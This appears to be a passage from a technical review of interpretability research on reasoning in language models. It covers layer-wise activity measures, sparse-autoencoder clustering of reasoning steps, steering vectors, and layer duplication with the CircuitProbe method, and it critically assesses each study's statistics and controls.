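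Training only layers 0 and 1 of Llama-3, which a weakly supported diagnosis had singled out, raised its GSM8K accuracy from 50.0% to 74.0%. Training the same number of parameters in the last two layers raised it to only 56.5%, so depth clearly matters here. But AdaLoRA reached 72.4% with the same number of parameters spread across the model, which suggests that much of the advantage over training all layers came from training fewer parameters.

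On the logic tasks, the active layers beat every other segment in both models. In Llama-3 on ProofWriter, for instance, they reached 57.7%, compared with 48.1% for the idle layers. However, the active segment was nearly twice as long, and Shao and colleagues did not try a block of the same length with different boundaries. The results therefore support training a large early-to-middle block but are little evidence of whether the computed boundaries are in the right place. The idle layers can also learn, since training them alone raised Llama-3's GSM8K accuracy by 15 points.

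### Whether harder problems use more layers

The layer boundaries that Shao and colleagues report give little support to their claim that harder tasks generally need more active reasoning layers. LogicalDeduction has two more active layers than ProofWriter in Llama-3, but two fewer in Qwen2. Which task is harder could depend on the model, but accuracy doesn't explain the pattern either. Before training, Qwen2 solved 79% of GSM8K and 34% of FOLIO, yet both tasks had 23 active layers.

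Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reach the opposite conclusion, that models do not use more of their depth for harder problems. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on HellaSwag (commonsense completion), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest). "Effective depth" is their estimate of the layer where a model stops building new features and starts refining what it has. They located it in three ways:

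- the layer where the average cosine similarity between updates and the residual stream turns from negative to positive, so that layers begin to reinforce existing content
- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final prediction drops below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the logit lens's five top tokens and the final five first exceeds 0.3

For two of the models the estimates were:

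| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | Cosine | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| | KL divergence | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| | Top-five overlap | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (64 layers) | Cosine | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| | KL divergence | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 60 | 60 |

None of the measures rises steadily with difficulty. But the conclusion that models under-use their depth depends on the measure used. The cosine measure puts the change about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the other two put it close to the end. The measures can also be unreliable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL rule gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME24 and layer 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability.

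The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. If a layer adds an update of length 3 at right angles to a residual stream of length 10, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after is 0.96, so Shao and colleagues would call the layer idle. But the cosine similarity between the update and the stream is zero, which Hu and colleagues read as a sign that the layer is writing a new feature. Changing the task also shifts the results by similar amounts in both papers, two layers for Shao and colleagues and often two or three for Hu and colleagues. One paper interprets such shifts as adaptation to the task and the other as rough constancy. Rough constancy seems the safer interpretation because the rules are so crude.

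In the earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that composition and preservation heads were mixed together on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, but separated into two clusters on the harder part. But these clusters come from a graph-drawing algorithm applied to two sets of questions. In the later version, they say that the graph results depend on how the graphs are constructed and visualised, and don't use them as primary evidence.

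A model can also handle a harder problem by generating more tokens. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to produce long chains of reasoning and found no significant increase in effective depth. They attribute the better reasoning to longer sequences. The trained versions seem to generate more tokens without using more of their layers.

### High and low dimension in the middle layers

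Studies also disagree about the intrinsic dimension of activations in the middle layers. Emily Cheng and colleagues, in work first posted in 2024, found that it peaks there, while Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that it falls. Both teams connect their result with abstraction.

Points along a spiral, for example, need only one coordinate, so their intrinsic dimension is 1 even though the spiral occupies three-dimensional space. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ between each vector and its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k = 20$:

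$$\frac{1}{\hat d_\ell} = \text{average of } \log\frac{r_k}{r_j} \text{ over all vectors and all } j < k$$

In a space of many dimensions, most neighbours lie at nearly the same distance. The ratios are then close to 1, their logarithms are small, and the estimate is large.

The teams applied this idea to different sets of points. Cheng and colleagues took one vector from the end of each of many unrelated passages of ordinary text, so their estimate reflects how richly a layer distinguishes between contexts. Zhang and colleagues took up to 30 vectors from each of 50 GSM8K answers. These vectors come from similar problems and from successive steps of the same answers, and a vector's 20 nearest neighbours could all belong to one answer. A middle layer might spread unrelated passages over many dimensions while keeping the steps of similar problems within far fewer.

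Sample size matters too, because nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low with few points in a high-dimensional space. This would flatten a peak but probably wouldn't turn it into a dip, so the choice of points seems the more likely explanation. Haim and McNamee also found that the profile for the same token in many contexts differed from the profile for varied tokens, although they used a different measure of dimension.

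The explanation is easy to test on a single model. Researchers could take one vector from each of several thousand maths problems, and 30 successive vectors from each of 50 passages of ordinary text. If the maths problems give a peak and the successive vectors give a dip, the sampling explains the conflict. If maths gives a dip and ordinary text gives a peak regardless of how the vectors are sampled, the subject matter explains it. In either case, a high or low dimension would be poor evidence of abstraction without a separate test, such as the two-vocabulary one.

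## Sorting the steps of a written chain of reasoning

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long solution before answering. Researchers can identify the types of reasoning step in a solution by reading it and marking what each passage does. Some instead search for keywords such as "wait", which is quicker but assumes that the word marks a real behaviour. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) calls manual inspection inherently subjective and uses clusters computed from the model's activations instead.

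### One trace labelled three ways

Suppose buses leave every 12 minutes from 9:00, and a model has to work out how long Ana waits if she arrives at 9:30. The table labels each sentence of an invented solution by keyword ("wait", "verify" or "alternatively"), by a human reader's categories and by cluster. The cluster names come from an earlier version of the paper, which lists 15 categories for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They were assigned by comparing the sentences with the published examples, without running the autoencoder.

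| Sentence | Keyword | Human reader | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I need to find how long Ana has to wait. | Reflection | State the task | Task Formulation |
| 2. Buses leave at 9:24 and 9:36. | None | Calculate | Numeric Calculation Steps |
| 3. 36 − 30 = 6, so she waits 6 minutes. | Reflection, if "waits" counts | Calculate | Numeric Calculation Steps |
| 4. Wait, is that correct? | Reflection | Check | Verifying Intermediate Steps |
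| 5. 24 + 12 = 36, and 30 + 6 = 36. | None | Check | Numeric Calculation Steps |
| 6. So that seems correct. | None | Check | Confirming Reasoning Steps |

The keyword rule finds the start of the check but misses the rest, and it wrongly flags the first sentence because the problem is about waiting. The human reader groups sentences 4 to 6 by their purpose. Sentence 5 is the hardest case for clustering because it looks like ordinary arithmetic and is a check only because of its place in the solution.

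### Clustering sentences by their activations

Venhoff and colleagues collected about 430,000 sentences from reasoning traces on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. They split the text at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and averaged the residual stream over the tokens in each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each average $x$:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

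TopK keeps the three largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero. The dictionary has only 5 to 50 features, whereas a typical sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands. With so few features, each must capture a difference that recurs across many sentences, so the autoencoder works as a clustering method. A sentence can belong to three clusters, but the later steering step uses only the strongest.

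A language model, o4-mini, names each cluster after reading 100 of the sentences that activate it most and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. A cheaper model then scores the resulting set of categories on three properties:

- consistency, or how accurately it can sort sentences into the categories from their descriptions
- completeness, or how well sentences fit the category they were assigned
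- independence, or the share of category pairs that it judges to be distinct

The researchers averaged the three scores and repeated the process for ten dictionary sizes at six layers, giving 60 candidates per model. Scores rose with the number of categories, so to avoid favouring long lists they looked for the "elbow" beyond which extra categories add little. Across models it lay at 10–20 categories, but the sets they chose for individual models had 5–15. They describe the search without giving a rule for locating the elbow, although the chord rule that Lombardo and colleagues used for stage boundaries could serve as one.

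To check whether the features were stable, the researchers retrained one 15-feature autoencoder with five random seeds and paired the features between runs. On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. But the paper reports that the directions of different categories within an autoencoder were often nearly parallel. If this is true of the retrained autoencoder, even mismatched features could pass the 0.7 threshold. The match rate would be more informative alongside the similarity between different features in the same run.

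*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) also trains sparse autoencoders on sentence-level activations. It reports that reflection and backtracking occupy separable regions among the learned directions, and that steering along those directions can strengthen or suppress each behaviour without retraining. It argues for an unsupervised method because many behaviours are hard to define by particular words. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead works from the text of the traces, automatically extracting criteria that describe the reasoning and clustering them. Such a method needs no access to activations, so it could in principle cover closed models too.

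### Steering a base model at selected tokens

Venhoff and colleagues used their categories to study what reasoning training adds to a base model. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to problems it tries, with distillation, which trains a model to imitate reasoning written by another model.

The researchers first ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and found the positions where the two predicted different next tokens. The autoencoder assigned each position a category. They then trained one steering vector per category, along with a small network that sets the steering strength, to make the base model predict the reasoning model's token. They added the vectors at about 37% of the base model's depth, a choice based on earlier work.

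To answer a new question, the two models run side by side. Where they agree on the next token, the system keeps it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a category and the matching vector steers the base model, which produces the token. The result is judged by how much of the accuracy gap it closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

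For example, steering raised Qwen2.5-7B from 71.5% to 90.7% on GSM8K. Its reasoning version scored 93.4%, so steering closed 19.2 of the 21.9 points, or about 88%. The full results for GSM8K and for MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, were:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K gap recovered | MATH500 gap recovered | Tokens steered (GSM8K, MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
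| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 83% | 95% | 7%, 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 71% | 83% | 9%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 88% | 50% | 7%, 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 94% | 60% | 12%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | 16%, 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | 18%, 13% |
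| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 15%, 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 23%, 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 29%, 23% |

Over all three maths benchmarks, the average was about 76% for the reinforcement-trained models and about 8% for the distilled models. The 11% given in the abstract for the distilled models matches the average over GSM8K and MATH500 only.

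The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds or changes the abilities themselves. The best evidence is the comparison at 32 billion parameters, where all three reasoning models start from the same base model and have similar gaps to close. But all four reinforcement-trained models come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the difference could partly reflect how that project trained them. All four also build on Qwen2.5, and the only Llama pair is distilled.

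Ablations on the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs show that the category, direction and position of the steering all matter, although position matters less in the larger model. The full system recovered about 77% of the gap in both pairs. Choosing a category at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model worse than it was without steering. Steering at random positions also made the small model worse, but it still recovered 28% of the gap in the large one.

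These controls don't make the base model independent, because the method still consults the reasoning model at every token. The reasoning model determines where to steer and which category to use, and the strength network learned from its predictions. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors applied to a small share of tokens can't contain the answers. That seems right for any single intervention, but over a long solution the reasoning model selects many positions and categories. A stronger test would train a small classifier to select them from the base model's activations alone.

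Failure to recover the gap is harder to interpret than success. The plain-language summary of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* says that imitation taught the models new skills, but the paper acknowledges that the way it trained the vectors may be the cause. The method clearly affects the results. An earlier version, which picked the steering strength from a fixed list, reported 37% recovery for the Llama pair on GSM8K, while the current one reports −3%.

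### Testing whether a keyword marks a behaviour

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested the keyword approach used by SEAL, an earlier steering method. SEAL splits a reasoning trace into paragraphs and uses words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" to label some of them as reflection or a change of approach. It computes a steering vector by subtracting the average activation of the remaining paragraphs from that of the labelled ones, then applies the vector with a negative strength to reduce reflection.

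The stability test cuts the trace just before a labelled paragraph and lets the model continue from there ten times, for up to 128 tokens each. The stability score is the share of continuations that show the labelled behaviour. If a paragraph is labelled as reflection and three of the ten continuations reflect, its score is 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so it fails.

Keyword matching flagged 541 paragraphs in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to 100 maths problems. Of these, 93.3% failed because the behaviour recurred in fewer than eight of ten runs. The behaviour never recurred for 54% of the flagged paragraphs, and it recurred in one to seven runs for another 39%. Ten runs are too few for a precise cut-off, since a paragraph with a true recurrence rate of 80% would fail about a third of the time.

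Zhuang and colleagues take an unstable match to be a poor sign of a real behaviour. They model the activation at a labelled paragraph as

$$h = z\,\delta + \text{content} + \text{noise}$$

where $\delta$ is the direction of the behaviour, and $z$ is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average stability score was 0.167, so on this model a vector built from all the matches contains only about a sixth of the possible signal.

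However, the test measures how strongly the preceding text leads to a behaviour, not whether the labelled paragraph performs it. If a model checks its work in only three runs out of ten, the trace in question may be one of those three, so the label could be correct even though the behaviour is hard to predict. To check the labels, someone would have to read the flagged paragraphs and judge what they do.

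Stability is still useful for choosing examples. On MATH-500 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model scored 18.2% without steering, 42.6% with SEAL and 49.6% when the vector used only the 36 paragraphs that passed. Five vectors built from equally small random samples averaged 42.5%, so the gain did not come from using fewer examples. A probe also separated the most stable paragraphs from ordinary ones more confidently than it separated the least stable ones, though its confidence correlated only weakly with stability overall.

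The full method also removes directions associated with the content of the question. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 78.4%, compared with 73.4% for SEAL and 60.8% without steering. The same vector beat SEAL by 5 and 6 points in two other 1.5-billion-parameter models, but both use the Qwen architecture, so transfer to other families remains untested. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold using MATH-500, the same benchmark they used for their main results.

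### Ranking features around reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, identified the words that mark "reasoning moments" by comparing word frequencies in DeepSeek-R1's traces with those in reference solutions to the same problems. They removed words that are common in books and chose ten of the remaining words partly by reading traces. They then scored each of 65,536 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B:

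$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{R}$ is the feature's average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its average everywhere else. Dividing by the sums gives the feature's share of all activation in each setting. The entropy $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally around all ten words and 0 if it responds around only one. A feature active only near "wait" therefore gets a low score.

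Once the words are fixed, the formula scores features automatically, but much of the later selection was manual. Galichin and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring features, read examples of when each was active, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified these one at a time on MATH-500. Accuracy rose by at least half a point for 9 features and fell by up to 4 points for 8. The full tests used the best 9, plus one that shortened the reasoning traces.

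The abstract's figures of 2.2% higher performance and 20.5% longer traces on MATH-500 come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.4% and lengthened traces by about 5%. Feature 16778 lengthened them by 20.5% but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Feature 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME 2024, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more of the 30 problems, and it made the traces slightly shorter. Longer reasoning does not seem to explain the improvements.

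Amplifying each of the six reasoning features in the published results, excluding the one chosen for shorter traces, raised scores above the unsteered model's on all three benchmarks, which is encouraging. But the features are all compared with the same baseline, so an unusually low score from the unsteered run would make them all look better, and MATH-500 had already been used to select them. The results table also doesn't include a comparison with unrelated features amplified by the same amount.

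Zhuang and colleagues improved accuracy by reducing reflection, while Galichin and colleagues improved it by amplifying features that include reflection. The token limit probably explains much of this difference. A small model limited to 4,096 tokens may never reach an answer if it keeps rechecking its work, whereas the larger model's traces on AIME averaged over 12,000 tokens. Increasing reflection is therefore not a reliable goal unless the model and token budget are specified.

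Galichin and colleagues also found almost none of their 46 features in an autoencoder trained on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the near-zero recovery that Venhoff and colleagues report for the corresponding distilled model. The result is not conclusive, since the procedure recovered at most 60% of the features even with both the reasoning model and reasoning data.

### Where human judgement remains

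All three groups made choices that their procedures didn't make for them:

| Choice | Venhoff and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues | Galichin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of text | Sentence | Paragraph | Six-token window |
| Categories | Learned, then named by a language model | Fixed by keywords | Ten words and 46 features, partly chosen by hand |
| Number | Elbow in the scores | Two: behaviour or ordinary step | Top 200, from the score distribution |
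| Layer read | Best-scoring region of six layers tried | 20 of 28 | 19 of 32 |

Several of the example "sentences" in the earlier version of Venhoff and colleagues' paper contain two or three sentences, and averaging over them can blend a calculation with the doubt that follows it. The choice of layer is also unsettled. In that version, the selected autoencoder was at layer 6 of 32 for one distilled model and layer 38 of 48 for another, and the number of categories ranged from 5 to 25. Differences between two models' category lists may therefore come from these settings as well as from how the models reason.

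Naming the clusters is the step that depends most on interpretation. One person labelled the 15 clusters for ORZ-7B without seeing the language model's names. Eight labels matched, six matched partly and one did not. The person tended to name the subject matter, writing "Calculate physical properties" where the language model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues think the language model's names describe the reasoning better, and they count 14 of 15 as agreement. But the clusters may partly follow subject matter, and a language model told to look for a "cognitive function" will tend to supply one. Another of their taxonomies includes "Stating Legal Rules", which is at least partly a topic.

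The automatic scores also agree only moderately with human scores. For consistency, completeness and independence, human–model agreement was 0.45–0.52 on scales where 1 is perfect, although it was much higher for well-defined categories. The paper doesn't report agreement between two people, so it isn't clear whether the language model is a poor judge or the categories are hard to apply. Having two people independently label the same few hundred sentences in context would help settle this, and would show whether the clusters are more repeatable than the manual reading they are meant to replace.

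## Predicting which layers improve reasoning when run twice

Layer duplication tests layers directly by running a block of them twice, whereas sorting the steps of a written solution doesn't show which layers produced them. If researchers duplicate layers 4 to 6 of a ten-layer model, the residual stream passes through layers 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-4-5-6-7-8-9. The weights stay the same, but the model needs more computation for each token. Unlike Lad and colleagues' repetition experiment, layer duplication repeats the block as a whole and is meant to raise the model's score on reasoning questions.

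When layers 4 to 6 run twice, layer 4 receives the output of layer 6, which never happened during training, so it is surprising that this can work. Duplicating some blocks raises a model's scores, but duplicating others makes it produce nonsense. CircuitProbe is an attempt to predict the useful blocks without trying them all.

### Ng's sweep of an 80-layer model

In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes a layer sweep he ran on Qwen2-72B in 2024. The model's 80 layers form 3,240 contiguous blocks, so he needed very short tests. He used 16 hard arithmetic questions, which the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and questions from EQ-Bench, which ask how strongly a person in a social scene would feel certain emotions. The best block to run twice was layers 45–51.

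Ng then duplicated those layers in a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to a public leaderboard. Its average score rose by 2.6%. The largest gain was 17.7% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, while instruction following fell by 2.1%. He had chosen the layers without using any of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, so this is good evidence that duplication can help beyond the questions used in the search.

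Ng's explanation is more doubtful. Repeating a single middle layer almost always made the model worse, so he concluded that the layers form "circuits" that only work as complete units. But in his second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), repeating only layer 33 of Qwen3.5-27B gave 87% of the gain from repeating the best block of eight layers. *One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports a test of all 666 blocks in Qwen3-4B, in which 14 of 35 single-layer repeats helped.

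### How CircuitProbe scores a block

A model with $L$ layers has $3(L-3)$ blocks of three to five layers, or 111 if it has 40 layers. Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, a single-author preprint, estimates that testing them all takes 15–30 GPU-hours. CircuitProbe instead runs 10 to 50 short texts through the unmodified model once. This takes about five minutes on an ordinary processor for a 14-billion-parameter model. It records five statistics at each layer $i$:

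- the size of the layer's update, $\lVert h_i - h_{i-1}\rVert$
- the cosine similarity between $h_i$ and $h_{i-1}$
- the growth in length, $\lVert h_i\rVert / \lVert h_{i-1}\rVert$
- the variance of the layer's output across the texts
- the effective rank of the updates

Two scores combine these statistics. Most terms are z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a block lies from the model's average. The stability score looks for a place where the updates settle down to a steady size:

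$$S_{\text{stability}} = 1.5\,z_{\text{gradient}} + z_{\text{growth}} + t_{\text{transition}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{rank}}$$

The gradient term is high when neighbouring layers make updates of similar size. The growth term is high for blocks where the variance grows at close to the model's median rate, and the transition term adds a bonus for blocks that follow much larger updates. Suppose the first seven layers make updates of size 60, 20, 6, 5, 5, 6 and 5. A block starting at the third layer would score well on the gradient term, because neighbouring updates from there on differ by at most 1. It would also get the bonus, because the two updates before it are much larger.

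The anomaly score looks for layers that change the residual stream a lot:

$$S_{\text{anomaly}} = z_{\text{change}} + z_{\text{sim}} + z_{\text{var}} + z_{\text{rank}}$$

Here $z_{\text{sim}}$ has its sign reversed, so lower similarity raises a block's score. Neither formula includes the growth in length, although it is one of the five statistics. Finally, CircuitProbe rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 across all the candidate blocks and gives each block the larger of the two.

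Panuganti doesn't explain the weights of 1.5 and 0.5. He developed the two scores after anomaly detection alone failed on Phi-4, where it ranked the best known block 93rd of 114, and after he compared activation profiles with the known locations of useful blocks. Because results on Phi-4 informed the method, Phi-4 can't serve as an independent test of it.

### Predictions for nine models

The table lists the top block by each score. Layers are numbered from zero, and each range includes both ends. The last column gives the best block among those that someone had duplicated and tested.

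| Model | Layers | Stability block | Anomaly block | Best in trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 5–9 | 37–39 | 6–10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 6–10 | 24–26 | 3–5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 8–10 | 33–35 | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 6–8 | 25–27 | |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 3–5 | 29–31 | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32 | 3–5 | 29–31 | 2–4 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 22 | 3–5 | 19–21 | |
| StableLM-2 (1.6B) | 24 | 6–8 | 21–23 | |
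| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 32 | 5–9 | 29–31 | |

Panuganti concludes that every model has two types of reasoning circuit, one early and one late. However, in any network, each of the two scores is highest at some block, and the rescaling gives both of those blocks a combined score of exactly 1. The method would therefore return two top-scoring blocks even for a model that gained nothing from duplication.

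The depths of the blocks are the only result that could have contradicted the claim, and the late depths are easy to explain without assuming that those layers do reasoning. In eight of the nine models, the anomaly block is the last three layers. Lad and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had already found unusually large changes at the end of the stack, and a score that is higher for larger changes will tend to be highest for those layers, whatever their function.

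The comparison with reasoning models is also weaker than Panuganti suggests. He writes that the two R1-Distill models have their circuits at the same positions as the models they came from, and infers that reinforcement learning doesn't move circuits. In the table, the Qwen version's stability block starts at the same layer as the original's but is two layers shorter, and its anomaly block is one layer later. The original Llama model isn't among the nine models. Both R1-Distill models were also produced by distillation, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

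### Testing the predictions by duplicating layers

Panuganti duplicated ten blocks of layers in Qwen2.5-7B, one block at a time. Duplicating layers 3–5 raised the maths score by 5.6 points, while duplicating layers 23–25 lowered it by 33.1 points. Accuracy on a small reasoning test stayed at 100% in both cases. Panuganti also tried twelve blocks in Mistral-7B, where duplicating layers 2–4 helped reasoning most, raising accuracy from 29.4% to 70.6%. The next best block raised it by 29.4 points, but duplicating layers 2–6 lowered it by 5.9 points.

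All these reasoning percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests the test had 17 questions. If so, Mistral improved substantially, from 5 correct answers to 12, but the best block beat the second-best by only two questions. Repeating layers 8–10 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to 94.1%, which would be one wrong answer.

More seriously, the text gives layers 3–5 as CircuitProbe's top stability prediction for Qwen2.5-7B, but the list of nine predictions gives layers 6–10. For Mistral, the text gives layers 2–4 and the list gives layers 3–5. The choice of test blocks seems to explain the mismatch. Panuganti moved the starting layer in steps of five and used two block lengths. This produces exactly ten blocks in a 28-layer model if the first starts at layer 3, and exactly twelve in a 32-layer model if the first starts at layer 2. Neither listed prediction is among these blocks.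 He may have taken the highest-scoring block on each grid, which would be reasonable, but then the experiment didn't test the method's top prediction.

This also affects the claim that the top predictions always match the best block or lie within two layers of it. The listed block for Qwen2.5-7B starts three layers later than the best tested one and ends five layers later. The listed blocks for Mistral and Phi-4 are each one layer off. But Panuganti also writes that shifting a block by a single layer removes the benefit or does harm. Either a prediction that is one layer off is a miss, or the boundaries are less precise than he claims, and tests in steps of five layers can't show which.

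The Phi-4 evidence comes from an existing sweep of 42 blocks with LLM Circuit Finder, a tool xlayn (2026) announced in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. The stability score ranked the best block, layers 6–10, sixth of 114. That would be fairly good for a score designed without knowing which block was best, but an engineer following the ranking would still have to test six blocks to reach it. The anomaly score ranked a second useful block, layers 33–38, fourth. That block has six layers, so it shouldn't have been among the candidates, which were meant to have three to five.

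### Gains and losses on 250 questions

Panuganti also tested six models on a broader set of 250 questions, including 100 maths word problems. The last column shows the change in accuracy as a number of questions.

| Model | Unmodified | With duplication | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
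| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

Panuganti concludes that duplication consistently helps models of up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. But an accuracy near 50% on 250 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 4.5 points if we treat the runs as independent. By that measure, only TinyLlama's 10-point gain is clearly distinguishable from chance. A paired comparison could be more sensitive because both versions of a model answered the same questions, but we would need to know how many answers changed in each direction, which he doesn't report.

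According to the paper's limitations section, TinyLlama's best block was ranked fourth. If the 10-point gain came from that block, it shows what duplication can achieve after trying several blocks, not what the top-ranked block achieves.

The scoring is also loose, because a response counted as correct if the expected answer appeared anywhere in it. A rambling response could therefore score by accident, which might be one reason why Qwen2.5-1.5B beat both of the larger models in its family. Mistral had gained 41 points on the 17-question reasoning test but lost 5.6 points here. Panuganti suggests that duplication strengthens particular reasoning skills while disrupting other skills, such as following instructions. Chance may also account for part of the gap, since the reasoning test was so short.

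*LLM Neuroanatomy II* suggests how much small tests can overstate the gain from the best configuration in a sweep. On 16 maths and 16 emotion questions, repeating the best single block in Qwen3.5-27B raised the sum of the two scores by 0.21. Ng then retested 397 leading configurations on 120 maths and 139 emotion questions, and none gained more than 0.13. The larger maths set had a different mix of questions, but one would expect some shrinkage after picking the best of thousands of noisy results.

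### Independent sweeps find other blocks

Several people have replicated layer duplication, but no independent test of CircuitProbe's score seems to have been published. The replications still give some idea of which blocks are useful. John Broadway (2026) tested 117 blocks in Qwen3-8B, one of the nine models, and published a version with layers 16–18 duplicated (*Qwen3-8B-RYS-16-19-GGUF*). Those layers are well away from both of CircuitProbe's predictions, 8–10 and 33–35, and fall inside the middle computation stage that Zhang and colleagues proposed for the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, he chose layers 18–21 (*Llama-3.1-8B-RYS-18-22-GGUF*), while CircuitProbe predicted 3–5 and 29–31 for its distilled version. Only his choice for Qwen2.5-7B, layers 8–11 (*Qwen2.5-7B-RYS-8-12-GGUF*), overlaps a prediction, and duplicating those layers improved maths but left reasoning unchanged.

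These mismatches don't refute the score, because Broadway weighed three small tests against each other and the predicted blocks might have helped too. In Qwen3-8B, 71 of the 117 blocks (about 60%) raised reasoning accuracy by more than 5 points, so an improvement from a predicted block is weak evidence for a method unless the method does better than random choice. Broadway also reports a negative result for SmolLM2-1.7B, so duplication doesn't always work.

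Ng's best blocks are hard to fit into the two-type account. His block in Qwen2-72B, layers 45–51 of 80, is a little past the middle, and the blocks he recommends for Qwen3.5-27B all lie between layers 26 and 34 of 64. Panuganti tested no models that large. Results from related methods are mixed. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that repeating the initial layers often helped, but they repeated only the attention part. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compared the effect of repeating each of six four-layer blocks with further training, and the two middle blocks usually did best. *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly* (2026) tried several positions to choose which three layers of a 28-layer speech model to run four times. Layers 9–11 gave better reasoning than layers 15–17, and repeating layers 3–5 made transcription worse.

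### What a fair test would need

CircuitProbe is fast and repeatable. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stability block started at the same layer for every calibration set Panuganti tried, whatever its size or content. On that model and Qwen2.5-7B, the starting layers also stayed the same in English, Hindi, Chinese and French. This is more repeatable than reading a plot, but a repeatable method can still choose unhelpful layers. The evidence so far doesn't justify using CircuitProbe instead of a sweep. At most, it could suggest which blocks to try first, which is close to Panuganti's advice to test the top three to five.

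The method also saves less time on the small models he recommends it for. A sweep of blocks of every length in Qwen3-4B took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card. Only 99 of the 666 blocks have three to five layers, so testing just those would take less than an hour and a half at the same rate.

An independent test should fix the formula and weights in advance and use models that played no part in designing them. It should duplicate every block of three to five layers, one block at a time, and check whether duplicating higher-scoring blocks produces larger gains. Ng compared predicted and measured gains for a different predictor, which he trained on thousands of measured configurations of Qwen3.5-27B. On 232 configurations held out of training, the rank correlation was 0.93. That predictor needs a large sweep first and may do well partly because neighbouring blocks behave alike,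 but the correlation is a much better measure of success than the position of one known block.

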